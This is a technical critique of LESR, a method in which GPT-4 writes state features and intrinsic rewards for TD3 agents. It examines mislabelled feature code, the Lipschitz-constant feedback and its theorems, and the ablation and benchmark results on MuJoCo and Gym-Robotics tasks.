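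The effect of the small weight $w$ depends on the size of $G$, and the prompt neither mentions $w$ nor limits the range of the reward. A Swimmer agent with a return of 100 over 1,000 steps receives an average task reward of 0.1 per step. If $G$ typically returned 5, the added term would also be 0.1 per step, matching the task reward. If $G$ stayed below 0.1, the added term would hardly matter.

### One added number in a maze

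Wang and colleagues expect good features to make the value function smoother, and they measured this in the maze where GPT-4 added the distance to the target. The maze is PointMaze, a Gym-Robotics task, and the measure is the Lipschitz constant:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(Q) = \max_{x_1 \neq x_2} \frac{|Q(x_1) - Q(x_2)|}{\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert}$$

After 500 training steps, the slope of the estimated value was 37.47 for the agent without the distance and 3.15 for the agent with it. A slope of 37 means two nearly identical inputs can have very different estimated values, so the agent can use little of what it learns at one position to estimate the values of nearby ones.

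Part of this drop would occur even if the estimated values stayed the same, because adding a feature to the input can only increase the distance between two inputs, which is the slope's denominator. The added feature, straight-line distance, changes by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the change in the four coordinates, so the denominator can grow by a factor of at most $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7. The measured drop is almost twelvefold, so most of it must come from the learned values.

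A smooth value function can still be wrong. For example, a network that gave every position the same value would have a Lipschitz constant of zero but would be useless. The agent with the distance feature also learned to reach the target sooner, which is better evidence that the feature helps, but this result comes from a single maze that suits the feature well.

### The Swimmer features, line by line

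For Swimmer, Wang and colleagues published the final feature functions from four separate searches, each with its own random seed. Many of the names in the code sound like physics, but the calculations often don't match them. Here is what the program from the second search adds to the state:

| Name in the code | What the code computes | What the result is |
|---|---|---|
| `relative_angles` | $s_2 - s_1$, $s_3 - s_2$, $s_4 - s_3$ and $s_5 - s_4$ | one difference between joint angles, and three differences that involve velocities |
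| `kinetic_energy` | half the sum of the squares of $s_3$ to $s_7$ | a rough measure of movement that ignores mass |
| `distance_moved` | $s_3$ | the forward velocity of the front tip |
| `sum_torques` | $\lvert s_5\rvert + \lvert s_6\rvert + \lvert s_7\rvert$ | the total angular speed |

The first row has an indexing mistake. The loop starts at `s[1]`, and the last angle is `s[2]`, so it should stop after one subtraction. It makes four instead. The other three subtract an angle from a velocity, the forward velocity from the sideways velocity, and the sideways velocity from an angular velocity.

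`distance_moved = s[3]` copies an input that the agent already has. The tip moves roughly $0.04 \times s_3$ metres in one step, so the copy is proportional to the distance covered in that step. It doesn't measure how far the swimmer has come since the start, and no function of a single state could, because the state leaves out the position. The program from the third search multiplies `s[3]` by a time step of 1.0, although the simulator's time step is 0.04 seconds, so the result is another exact copy. The fourth program also copies `s[3]` under the name `distance_moved`.

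`sum_torques` does not measure torque, because the torques are actions and `revise_state` never receives them. The word probably comes from the part of the task description about applying torque to the joints. Angular speed is also a poor stand-in for torque, since a joint can keep turning with its motor off, and a motor can push hard against the water while the joint barely moves.

The third program adds a gravitational energy term, with mass and length both set to 1:

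$$\text{potential energy} = 9.81 \sin(s_0)$$

The feature is 9.81 times the sine of the angle at which the front link points, which would suit a rod that swings up and down like a pendulum. The swimmer, however, moves in the horizontal x–y plane, and MuJoCo's *XML Reference* gives a default gravity that points straight down the vertical z-axis. The swimmer's height never changes, so its gravitational energy is constant.

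The hinge angles `s[1]` and `s[2]` already measure how far each link is bent relative to the one before it. All four programs compute relative angles by subtracting one from the other, presumably to get the angle between neighbouring links, but the result compares the two bends. It is zero when both joints bend equally in the same direction, which gives the swimmer a C shape, and large when they bend in opposite directions, as in an S. This could well help an agent learn a snake-like stroke, even if the name is misleading. The older documentation may have contributed to the confusion, since it describes the angles as measured from the x-axis in one place and as joint angles in its table.

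### Why a mislabelled feature can still help

The networks receive only the numbers, so a wrong name has no direct effect on them. Take the copy of `s[3]`. The first layer of a network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the copy sits at position $j$, its contribution together with the original is

$$a_3 s_3 + a_j s_3 = (a_3 + a_j)\, s_3$$

where $a_3$ and $a_j$ are the two weights. The network can't represent anything it couldn't represent before. But training adjusts both weights, so the network's response to forward velocity changes about twice as fast. Since forward velocity makes up nearly all of the environment reward on Swimmer, this is a sensible input to emphasise.

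The so-called potential energy can help for a different reason. The simulator doesn't limit the angle of the front tip, so a full turn changes the angle but not its sine or the direction the swimmer points. The first and fourth programs include both the sine and the cosine, which together fully determine the direction.

Other features probably contribute very little. A network's first layer can already compute the difference between any two inputs, so the mixed subtractions in the second program mainly add weights to train. The factor of 9.81 also makes one input much larger than most of the others, which can disturb early training unless the inputs are rescaled. Wang and colleagues' main ablation removes all the generated features from the networks' inputs at once, so it can't show which of them helped.

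### Which features recurred

Wang and colleagues sorted the Swimmer features into five groups, named after GPT-4's comments in the code, and counted how many of the four searches produced each group. The count changes somewhat if it goes by what the code computes:

| Group | Published count | What the four programs compute |
|---|---|---|
| Sine or cosine of the angles | 4 of 4 | all three angles in two programs; only the front tip's angle in one, inside the "potential energy"; none in one |
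| Relative angles | 4 of 4 | the difference between the two joint angles, in all four |
| Kinetic energy | 4 of 4 | squared angular velocities in all four; squared forward velocity in three |
| Distance moved | 3 of 4 | a copy of the forward velocity, in three |
| Sum of torques | 1 of 4 | the total angular speed, in one |

Only the program from the second search has no sine or cosine, although the published table marks it as having them. All four programs include the squared angular velocities and the difference between the joint angles. Each program adds between four and ten new entries.

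Wang and colleagues take this consistency as evidence that the recurring features are important and the method is robust. But all four searches used GPT-4 with the same prompts, so the features could recur because GPT-4 tends to write them for this kind of task, whether or not they help.

The names also affect how Wang and colleagues interpret the features. They read the kinetic energy and the sum of torques as signals to avoid excessive actions. But the feature named the sum of torques contains no information about the actions, and both features only describe the state. Whether the agent should have more or less of either depends on the reward.

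### The same mistake in a reward

LESR's prompt requires the reward to use the new features, so a mislabelled feature can easily end up in the training objective, where the agent can't learn to ignore it. Prompts in later rounds also include the earlier code, and a name such as `sum_torques` could lead GPT-4 to write a penalty for effort.

A sample reward in Wang and colleagues' overview of the method shows how this could happen. It has two visible terms. One is the forward velocity, `s[3]`. The other, named `penalty_torque`, is

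$$-\ln(1 + x)$$

where $x$ is the last entry of the updated state. The sample is abbreviated and leaves open which feature comes last. In the second search's program it would be `sum_torques`, the total angular speed.

Suppose the reward is the sum of these two terms, and a swimmer with a return of 100 turns its joints at a total of 5 radians per second. With $w = 0.02$, the penalty is about 0.036 per step, which is more than a third of the 0.1 that the swimmer receives from the task and about 180 times the largest effort penalty in the environment reward. Swimming would still give a higher reward than lying still, but the agent would have a reason to prefer a slower stroke. A swimmer that applied torque without moving its joints would receive no penalty.

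In the programs from the third and fourth searches, the last entry is the copy of the forward velocity. The same two terms would then add up to

$$s_3 - \ln(1 + s_3)$$

This is zero when the swimmer is still and positive when it moves in either direction. At half a metre per second, it is 0.09 for swimming forwards and 0.19 for swimming backwards, so the agent would get more intrinsic reward for going the wrong way. At −1 metre per second or below, the logarithm has no finite value, so the calculation fails. No evidence shows that any of the four searches combined its features with this reward, since GPT-4 writes the two functions as a pair. But the line of code is the same in each case, and only the order of the features determines whether it penalises movement or rewards going backwards.

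On Swimmer, the environment reward would outweigh the second error. Swimming backwards at half a metre per second reduces the environment reward by 0.5 per step and adds less than 0.004 in intrinsic reward. In a task that gives a reward only on success, nothing offsets a mistake in the intrinsic reward until the agent first succeeds.

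## Returns and Lipschitz constants as feedback between rounds

GPT-4 writes its first features and rewards before any agent has trained with them, so mistakes like those in the Swimmer programs can only show up in the training results. After each round, LESR reports back to GPT-4 how well the agent trained with each candidate pair of functions performed, along with a Lipschitz constant for each entry in that agent's state. Performance scores are standard feedback in this kind of search, but the Lipschitz constants are particular to LESR, and Wang and colleagues support their use with three theorems and an ablation.

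### The search loop

One round of the search goes as follows:

1. GPT-4 answers the current prompt six times, which gives six pairs of functions.
2. The system trains six agents in parallel, one with each pair, for 800,000 steps each.
3. It records each agent's final performance and computes the Lipschitz constants.
4. A second prompt gives GPT-4 these results and asks for an analysis with suggestions.
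5. The system adds the code it has tried and GPT-4's suggestions to the original request, which starts the next round.

After three rounds, the system trains a new agent from scratch for one million steps with the best pair. The search before that trains 18 agents for a total of 14.4 million steps. GPT-4 writes the first six pairs before there are any results, so it has feedback only for the other 12. The pseudocode also includes an analysis after the third round, but no request to GPT-4 follows it, so it is never used as feedback.

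Unlike Eureka's prompt, LESR's request keeps the history of all earlier rounds, including the ideas that failed.

The analysis prompt lists the performance of each pair, then introduces the Lipschitz constants with the words "Most importantly". It describes the constants as showing which features are more related to the reward and which make the reward function smoother. Its tips for GPT-4 are to work out why any pair with very low performance failed, to look for what went wrong with features that have very large constants, and to consider how to improve both functions. The prompt ends with an instruction to think step by step.

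None of these numbers describes the intrinsic reward. LESR's constants relate the features only to the environment reward, whereas Eureka's reward reflection reports the value of every reward component during training. If good features come with a harmful intrinsic reward, GPT-4 gets a low score and constants that don't identify the cause, so it could easily rewrite the feature function instead of the reward function.

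Wang and colleagues' appendix describes the numbers in this prompt as performance and "correlation coefficients", but the prompt and the formulas use Lipschitz constants. Correlation coefficients and Lipschitz constants can rank the same features in opposite orders.

### One slope per feature

The system computes the constants from the agent's own episodes. For each entry of the extended state, original or generated, it pairs the value $x_t$ at every step with the environment reward $r_t$ at that step. The constant is the steepest slope between any two steps of the episode:

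$$C = \max_{t \neq t'} \frac{|r_t - r_{t'}|}{|x_t - x_{t'}|}$$

A large Lipschitz constant means that a small change in the feature can come with a large change in reward. Such a relationship would be hard for a network to learn, at least if the feature were its only input.

After each episode, the system updates a running average:

$$C \leftarrow \tau\, C + (1-\tau)\, C_{\text{new}}$$

Here $\tau$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the average changes. Averaging smooths out some of the chance variation, but a maximum can vary widely. If $\tau$ is 0.9 and a feature's constant is normally 5, one episode with a constant of 1,000 lifts the average to 104.5, and the average takes another 29 normal episodes to fall below 10. An agent on Swimmer completes 800 episodes during the search, so one odd episode near the end could account for most of the number that GPT-4 receives.

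### How scale and near-ties distort the constant

In an episode of three steps with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, a useful feature might have the values 0, 0.1 and 1. The steepest slope is between the first two steps, where the reward rises by 0.5 while the feature rises by 0.1, so the Lipschitz constant is 5. The table compares this feature with the same feature multiplied by ten and with some arbitrary large numbers. The last column is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.

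| Feature | Values | Lipschitz constant | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| useful feature | 0, 0.1, 1 | 5 | 0.91 |
| useful feature × 10 | 0, 1, 10 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| arbitrary numbers | 600, −500, 650 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Multiplying the feature by ten divides its constant by ten without adding any information. The arbitrary numbers have almost no correlation with the reward, yet their constant is 1/250 of the useful feature's. GPT-4 could therefore follow the prompt's advice about large constants just by scaling features up.

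The constant is also very sensitive to feature values that nearly coincide. If a fourth step is added where the useful feature is 0.1001 and the reward is 0.6, it differs from an existing step by 0.0001 in the feature and 0.1 in the reward. The constant then jumps from 5 to 1,000, while the correlation only falls from 0.91 to 0.83.

Near-ties like this are unavoidable in a long episode. Among 1,000 random values between 0 and 1, the closest two are typically about a millionth apart. If something other than the feature makes the reward differ by 0.1 between those two steps, the constant is 100,000. On Swimmer, for example, a joint passes through the same angle twice in every stroke, once in each direction, and the swimmer's speed may differ between the two. Random noise with a range of 1,000 also has near-ties, but its closest values are about 0.001 apart. With rewards between 0 and 1, its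 constant is a few hundred, so the noise looks far better than the useful feature.

If a feature takes only two values, many pairs of steps have the same value but different rewards, and the formula divides by zero. If the program skips those pairs, even a feature set to 0 or 1 by a coin flip gets a constant no larger than the difference between the highest and lowest reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, that constant is at most 1, and a feature that exactly equals the reward also has a constant of 1.

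The published Swimmer programs show how this could reward a mistake. The third program's copy of the forward velocity uses the wrong time step, which reduces the feature's Lipschitz constant to 1/25 of its correct value without changing the information the feature carries. The factor of 9.81 in the "potential energy" lowers that feature's constant almost tenfold compared with a plain sine.

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation first would fix the problem of units. Using a high percentile of the slopes instead of the maximum would reduce the effect of near-ties. Even with both changes, the constant would not measure relevance, although the analysis prompt treats it as if it did.

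### From a smooth reward to a smooth value function

There is good evidence for LESR's underlying concern that value functions are hard to learn. In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) trained the value network more often in each iteration of a basic policy-gradient algorithm. That change alone made the algorithm match or beat PPO on standard continuous-control tasks. Features that make the value function easier to fit would therefore plausibly help too. LESR's theorems are meant to show that a lower Lipschitz constant between state and reward makes the value function easier to fit.

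Theorem 3.4 starts from a sensible observation. Suppose a network fits all its training examples exactly. At a new point, its error is then at most

$$\big(\mathrm{Lip}(u^*) + \mathrm{Lip}(u)\big) \times d$$

where $u^*$ is the true function, $u$ is the network's function and $d$ is the distance to the nearest training example. If the true function is less steep, this upper limit is lower, provided that $d$ stays the same.

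Wang and colleagues keep $d$ the same by assuming that the new representation only swaps data points among themselves and leaves every other point where it was (Assumption 3.3). LESR instead adds dimensions, which moves points further apart, so $d$ can grow. Doubling every input, for instance, halves the slope of the true function but doubles the distance to the nearest example, so their product stays the same.

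The assumption also leaves the theorem almost nothing to compare when states are continuous. Swapping two states with rewards 0 and 1 gives the first a reward of 1, while the states right next to it keep rewards close to 0. The reward now jumps between them, so its slope is no longer finite. The assumption requires the slope not to increase, so if it was finite before, only states with the same reward can be swapped, which leaves the reward function unchanged.

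The proof has another gap because it equates the upper bound on the error with the worst error. Reducing this bound is encouraging but does not guarantee a lower error.

### The drop on Ant

Wang and colleagues tested directly whether LESR makes the reward smoother on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They ran the final policy for 20 episodes of 1,000 steps and computed the Lipschitz constant of the environment reward with respect to the whole state. It was 560.2 for the original state and 168.1 for the generated representation, about a third as large.

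How much this drop means depends on whether the second measurement included the original state. Wang and colleagues' notation covers only the generated features, but the published functions return the original state with the new features appended. If the measurement used that full output, part of the drop is automatic, as in the maze example, and adding random numbers would have the same effect. If it used only the new features, the drop was not automatic but could still come from the units of those features. Repeating the measurement with arbitrary features of the same number and size would show how much of the drop is due to what GPT-4 wrote.

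By the same reasoning, the feedback conflicts with the theory. The theorems concern the constant of the whole state, but GPT-4 receives one constant per dimension, which Wang and colleagues intend as a guide to "identifying and eliminating undesired dimensions". Removing a dimension, even one with a very large constant of its own, can only bring states closer together, so it raises the constant of the whole state or leaves it unchanged.

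There may still be good reasons to delete such a feature. It may give the network more weights to train or vary erratically, and the theorems cover neither problem.

### When small differences grow

Theorem B.4 connects the slope of the reward to the slope of the value function. Suppose two episodes start in states a small distance $\delta$ apart, and neither the simulator nor the policy involves any chance. If one step can increase the distance between two states by a factor of at most $K_2$, then after $t$ steps the episodes are at most $K_2^t\,\delta$ apart. If the reward has a Lipschitz constant of $K_1$, the rewards at that step differ by at most $K_1 K_2^t\,\delta$. Discounting multiplies this by $\gamma^t$, and adding up $H$ steps gives

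$$\mathrm{Lip}(V) \;\le\; K_1\,\frac{1-(\gamma K_2)^H}{1-\gamma K_2}$$

Here $V$ is the policy's value function. Halving $K_1$ halves the upper limit, which is the main reason Wang and colleagues ask GPT-4 for features with low constants. But the fraction that multiplies $K_1$ can matter far more than $K_1$. The next table gives the fraction's value for $\gamma = 0.99$ and an episode of 1,000 steps.

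| $K_2$ | Factor multiplying $K_1$ |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 |
| 1.0 | 100 |
| 1.01 | about 950 |
| 1.1 | about $10^{38}$ |

Once $\gamma K_2$ exceeds 1, differences between states grow faster than the discount shrinks them. A threefold reduction in $K_1$, like the one on Ant, then makes no practical difference to the limit.

The proof also leaves out the growth caused by differences between actions. It defines $K_2$ for the simulator, with the state and the action as inputs, but then includes only the difference between the states. A policy usually chooses different actions in different states, so $K_2$ has to include the slope of the policy as well. *On Training in Imagination* (2026), which studies agents that practise inside a learned model of their environment, uses a separate Lipschitz constant for the policy.

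Measurements on simulated robots show that a value of $K_2$ above 1 is realistic. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with three algorithms, including TD3, on seven control tasks. They then made tiny changes to the state and measured how quickly the resulting episodes diverged, using the maximal Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ (a different quantity from the Lipschitz constant). The distance between two episodes grows roughly as $e^{\lambda t}$, so $K_2$ must be at least $e^{\lambda}$.

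With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discount offsets this growth only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.01. For agents trained with Dreamer V3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, Young and Pugeault measured $\lambda$ between 0.13 and 0.17 on three tasks with a two-legged walker and 0.034 on a running cheetah. These robots closely resemble LESR's Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Even for the cheetah, the factor in Theorem B.4 is nearly $10^{12}$.

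TD3 agents also had positive exponents on the walker and cheetah tasks. Their exponents were negative on simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, so small differences died out and the theorem could give a useful limit.

Young and Pugeault also illustrate the effect of such an exponent by changing a walker's starting torso angle by 0.0005 degrees. The episodes had clearly separated after about 50 steps, and their total rewards differed considerably.

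An enormous upper limit on the value function's steepness may be loose, so the function itself may be much less steep. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) gives an example in which the value function really is that steep. The state is a single number between −1 and 1. At every step the policy multiplies it by a fixed factor above 1, until it reaches one of the ends and stays there. The cost at each step is the state's distance from zero, which has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1.

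Suppose the factor is 1.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the state starts at exactly zero, it never moves and the total cost is zero. If it starts a millionth away from zero, the total cost is about 26, and if it starts a thousandth away, about 54. The cost function is very smooth, yet the value function rises almost vertically beside zero. Over 1,000 steps, its slope at zero equals the limit in Theorem B.4, about $10^{38}$.

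More generally, Wang, Herbert and Gao proved that the value function has a finite slope at a starting state when $\lambda$ is below $-\ln\gamma$. Above that threshold, the strongest general guarantee is a weaker property called Hölder continuity:

$$|V(s) - V(s')| \le C\,\lVert s - s'\rVert^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda}$$

For an exponent of 0.16, as on the walking task, $\alpha$ is about 0.06. Two states would have to be more than 60,000 times closer together to halve the guaranteed limit on their difference in value. This result applies to episodes that never end. In an episode of limited length, the slope stays finite but can still be extremely large.

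### A limit too loose to help

Theorem B.8 is the last link in Wang and colleagues' argument. It concerns an agent that has the value function of some policy and always picks the action that looks best according to it. The theorem limits how far this agent can fall short of the best possible policy. In its simplest form, the largest shortfall in any state is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma K_1 D_1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1-(\gamma K_2)^H}{1-\gamma K_2}$$

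where $D_1$ is the largest distance between any two states.

If a new representation multiplies every input by ten, $K_1$ falls to a tenth of its old value and $D_1$ becomes ten times larger. Their product stays the same, which is correct because a change of units shouldn't affect how good a policy can be. However, GPT-4 receives Lipschitz constants but not the distances between states.

The limit in Theorem B.8 is also too loose to explain any improvement. Let $R$ be the difference between the highest and lowest reward that any state gives. The reward can't change by more than $K_1$ times the distance, so $K_1 D_1$ is at least $R$ for every possible representation. The second fraction is at least 1, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the limit is at least $198R$, even with perfect features. That is almost twice the largest possible shortfall, because the discount weights add up to at most 100 and two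 policies therefore can't differ by more than $100R$.

Smoothness may still help networks learn, and *On Training in Imagination* treats it more carefully. In its analysis, lower Lipschitz constants reduce the effect of errors in the agent's learned model, but a representation with lower constants may also make those errors larger. LESR doesn't learn such a model, but it faces a similar trade-off because a smooth feature can leave out information the agent needs.

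### Running the loop without the constants

The Lipschitz constants may still be useful feedback even though the theory behind them is weak. Wang and colleagues tested this by repeating the whole search without them, so that GPT-4 received only the performance of each pair. The table compares the results with full LESR and with ordinary TD3, which uses the original state and reward. It shows average returns ± standard deviations over five random seeds.

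| Task | TD3 | LESR without the constants | Full LESR | Change without the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,680 ± 1,556 | 10,443 ± 304 | 10,614 ± 511 | −2% |
| Hopper | 3,194 ± 508 | 3,362 ± 109 | 3,425 ± 144 | −2% |
| Walker2d | 3,952 ± 446 | 4,356 ± 335 | 4,433 ± 435 | −2% |
| Ant | 3,533 ± 1,265 | 3,242 ± 460 | 4,343 ± 1,171 | −25% |
| Swimmer | 85 ± 34 | 117 ± 6 | 164 ± 8 | −29% |

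Removing the Lipschitz constants made almost no difference on the first three tasks, where the gaps were smaller than the variation between seeds, but it greatly reduced performance on Ant and Swimmer. Wang and colleagues write that the version without the constants still outperforms TD3, but its average on Ant was lower than TD3's.

The Swimmer result is the clearest, since the gap is about six times the larger standard deviation. However, the published learning curves show several training runs with the same best pair of functions, so the standard deviations seem to measure only the variation between training runs and not the variation between searches. GPT-4 could have written a better program in one search than in the other for reasons unrelated to the Lipschitz constants.

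Wang and colleagues also ran full LESR with three candidates per round instead of six, which suggests how much searches can vary. The average return fell from 164 to 142 on Swimmer and from 10,614 to 9,740 on HalfCheetah, but rose from 4,343 to 5,156 on Ant, although a smaller search should be no better. On Swimmer, the loss from removing the constants was about twice as large as the difference between the two searches. The loss was not much larger than that difference on Ant, and only a fifth as large on HalfCheetah. The ablation is thus moderate evidence that the constants helped on Swimmer and weak evidence that they helped on Ant.

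If the Lipschitz constants did help, smoothness may not have been the reason. A list with one number per feature might lead GPT-4 to review its features one by one instead of rewriting the whole program. The constants can also reveal a few real faults, such as a feature that never changes, which produces a division by zero or an enormous slope, depending on how the program handles ties. Repeating the search with the same constants in shuffled order would help to separate these explanations. Whether any of this feedback is better than asking GPT-4 for more programs is discussed later.

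### Two other ways to measure smoothness

The method needs a different measure for tasks that give a reward only on success. If the reward is 0 at every step of a failed episode, every slope in that episode is also 0, and the slopes give GPT-4 no information about the features. Wang and colleagues propose two alternatives.

The first replaces the reward at each step with the discounted return of the episode. If every step of an episode receives the same return, the slopes within that episode are again zero, so the comparison has to cover several episodes. Two episodes that pass through nearly the same feature value but end differently then produce a huge constant, even for a good feature.

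The second alternative measures the value network itself. A network consists of layers, and each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. The *spectral norm* of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. With the usual activation functions, which don't add any stretching of their own, multiplying the norms of all the layers gives an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant:

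$$\mathrm{Lip}(V) \le \lVert W_1\rVert_2 \cdot \lVert W_2\rVert_2 \cdots \lVert W_N\rVert_2$$

This bound is closer to the quantity in the theorems because it applies to the value function instead of the reward. But it may be far above the true slope, since the layers rarely all stretch the same input as much as they can. It is also a single number for the whole network, so it doesn't identify which feature GPT-4 should change.

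Wang and colleagues compared the alternatives with the ordinary version on four MuJoCo tasks, with three candidates per round.

| Task | TD3 | Reward at each step | Discounted return | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,533 ± 1,265 | 5,156 ± 267 | 4,451 ± 1,533 | 3,649 ± 1,709 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,680 ± 1,556 | 9,740 ± 761 | 8,926 ± 1,487 | 10,831 ± 341 |
| Hopper | 3,194 ± 508 | 3,371 ± 136 | 3,406 ± 482 | 3,179 ± 593 |
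| Swimmer | 85 ± 34 | 142 ± 8 | 60 ± 11 | 50 ± 2 |

No measure was best on every task. The spectral norm did best on HalfCheetah but barely beat TD3 on Ant, and on Swimmer both alternatives did worse than TD3, which uses no generated features. If the smoothness of the value function were the main reason for LESR's gains, the measure closest to it should have done better. The results fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that numbers for individual features give GPT-4 more specific feedback than a single number for the network.

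Wang and colleagues conclude that both alternatives are feasible and that the ordinary version is more stable. The ordinary version's results varied less than those with the discounted return on all four tasks, but results with the spectral norm varied least on HalfCheetah and Swimmer. All four tasks give a reward at every step, so the comparison does not show how the alternatives perform on tasks with rare rewards, for which Wang and colleagues proposed them.

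## What the LESR experiments on simulated robots found

Wang and colleagues tested LESR on 11 simulated robot tasks. On a few of them, agents trained with the generated code did far better than ordinary TD3 agents. On most of the others, the improvement was modest, and the results varied a lot between training runs.

### Scores on 11 tasks

The November 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the programs, and TD3 trained the agents with its original settings. Five of the tasks are MuJoCo locomotion tasks, scored by return. They are Swimmer, HalfCheetah (a flat, two-legged runner), Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs) and Ant (four legs).

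The other six tasks come from Gym-Robotics and are scored by success rate. In the three AntMaze tasks, the four-legged robot walks to a target in a maze. In FetchPush, a robot arm pushes a block to a target. In the two Adroit tasks, a robot hand opens a door or hammers in a nail.

The table shows averages and standard deviations over five random seeds, after one million steps of final training.

| Task | TD3 | Eureka | LESR | LESR's gain over TD3 |
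|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,680 ± 1,556 | 10,401 ± 289 | 10,614 ± 511 | 10% |
| Hopper | 3,194 ± 508 | 3,346 ± 423 | 3,425 ± 144 | 7% |
| Walker2d | 3,952 ± 446 | 3,606 ± 1,010 | 4,433 ± 435 | 12% |
| Ant | 3,533 ± 1,265 | 2,578 ± 1,086 | 4,343 ± 1,171 | 23% |
| Swimmer | 84.9 ± 34.0 | 98.1 ± 31.1 | 164.2 ± 7.6 | 93% |
| AntMaze, open | 0 | 0.13 ± 0.04 | 0.17 ± 0.06 | 17 points |
| AntMaze, medium | 0 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.10 ± 0.05 | 10 points |
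| AntMaze, large | 0 | 0 | 0.07 ± 0.03 | 7 points |
| FetchPush | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.07 ± 0.03 | 0.91 ± 0.08 | 84 points |
| AdroitHandDoor | 0.53 ± 0.44 | 0.83 ± 0.08 | 0.88 ± 0.12 | 34 points |
| AdroitHandHammer | 0.28 ± 0.32 | 0.32 ± 0.45 | 0.53 ± 0.38 | 25 points |

LESR's average gain is 29% on MuJoCo and 30 percentage points on Gym-Robotics. Each average depends heavily on one task. The MuJoCo gain falls to 13% without Swimmer, and the Gym-Robotics gain falls to 19 points without FetchPush.

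With only five runs per method, chance alone can produce a sizeable gap between two averages. The standard error measures the typical size of such a gap. Based on the published standard deviations, LESR's lead over TD3 is about five standard errors on Swimmer and more than 20 on FetchPush, but only about one to two on the other four MuJoCo tasks and the two Adroit tasks. None of those six smaller leads is convincing alone, but because LESR is ahead on all six tasks, together they suggest a real advantage over TD3.

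LESR's gains in AntMaze are small but clear, since TD3 never reached the target. Even in the open maze, LESR's agents failed more than 80% of the time.

The FetchPush score of 0.91 is not comparable with scores from the standard version of the task, which requires the robot to keep the block at the target. Wang and colleagues treated the task as finished once the block was within 0.05 of the target, so a block that slid across it without stopping would presumably count as a success.

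### How strong was the baseline?

A weak baseline makes any method look better, so it helps to compare the TD3 scores with other groups' scores. *OffCon$^3$* (2021) lists results for Hopper and Ant from two implementations of TD3. *Advanced Policies* reprints new scores for HalfCheetah and Walker2d that Fujimoto, who led the work on TD3, and colleagues published in 2023. All these scores are for one million steps.

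| Task | TD3 in the LESR experiments | LESR | TD3 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,680 | 10,614 | 10,574 |
| Hopper | 3,194 | 3,425 | 3,498 and 3,564 |
| Walker2d | 3,952 | 4,433 | 3,946 |
| Ant | 3,533 | 4,343 | 4,372 and 5,700 |

LESR clearly beats the plain TD3 results reported elsewhere only on Walker2d. The comparison is rough because the task versions may differ and the Hopper and Ant figures are the best averages at any point in training, which are higher than final scores. Still, a good implementation of TD3 seems able to match most of LESR's gains on these four tasks without any generated code.

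On Swimmer, TD3's original discount factor of 0.99 lowers the baseline's score. LESR scored 164, about half of what Franceschetti and colleagues got from plain TD3 with a discount factor of 0.9999. *CEM-RL* (2018) had already reported an average of 350 for a method that combines evolutionary search with reinforcement learning.

*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found a similar effect in a version of Swimmer that never resets. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 improved TD3's reward rate by 709%, measured relative to random actions. But the same change made TD3 25% worse at getting a humanoid to stand up and hurt performance overall. Using one discount factor for every task was therefore reasonable, but it left unusually large room for improvement on Swimmer, the task that contributes most to LESR's MuJoCo average.

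### A smaller Eureka

Eureka averaged 2% below TD3 on MuJoCo and 8 points above it on Gym-Robotics. Wang and colleagues gave Eureka the same budget as LESR, 18 candidates instead of the 80 in each of its original runs, and trained its agents with TD3 instead of PPO. Equal budgets make the comparison fair at that size, but the results are little evidence of how Eureka performs with the search it was designed for.

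*Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (2024) also tested a single-round version of Eureka. The paper's method uses a language model to recognise important states that a team of agents should explore. The paper argues that a comparison with the full Eureka would have been unfair because Eureka's search needs much more sampling and training. The single-round version performed about as well as the paper's method on a simple box-pushing task but failed on a task with hidden switches.

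In LESR's results after 300,000 steps, Eureka's scores on Hopper, Ant and Swimmer have a standard deviation of exactly 0.0, even though they supposedly cover five seeds. Each of those scores probably comes from a single run.

### Features without the reward, and the reward without the features

LESR changes both the agent's inputs and its reward, so Wang and colleagues tested each part separately. One version gives the agent the new features but no intrinsic reward. Another adds the intrinsic reward but hides the features from the agent's networks and uses them only to compute that reward. A third version keeps both parts but runs only one round of 10 candidates, so GPT-4 never receives feedback. The table shows each version's change from TD3.

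| Task | Features only | Added reward only | One round, no feedback | Full LESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | +3% | −2% | +1% | +10% |
| Hopper | +4% | −1% | −11% | +7% |
| Walker2d | +5% | +1% | +6% | +12% |
| Ant | +52% | +12% | +20% | +23% |
| Swimmer | +55% | +89% | +1% | +93% |
| **MuJoCo average** | +24% | +20% | +3% | +29% |
| AntMaze, open | 0 | +15 | +16 | +17 |
| AntMaze, medium | 0 | +7 | 0 | +10 |
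| AntMaze, large | 0 | +6 | +4 | +7 |
| FetchPush | +71 | −1 | +70 | +84 |
| AdroitHandDoor | −7 | +10 | −30 | +34 |
| AdroitHandHammer | −6 | +1 | +13 | +25 |
| **Robotics average (points)** | +10 | +6 | +12 | +30 |

(Three averages differ slightly from the published ones, which are 21% for the added reward on MuJoCo, and 8 and 10 points for the first and third versions on robotics. The last two match what you get by dividing the six tasks' total by seven. The article also mentions seven robotics tasks in one place, but its table lists six.)

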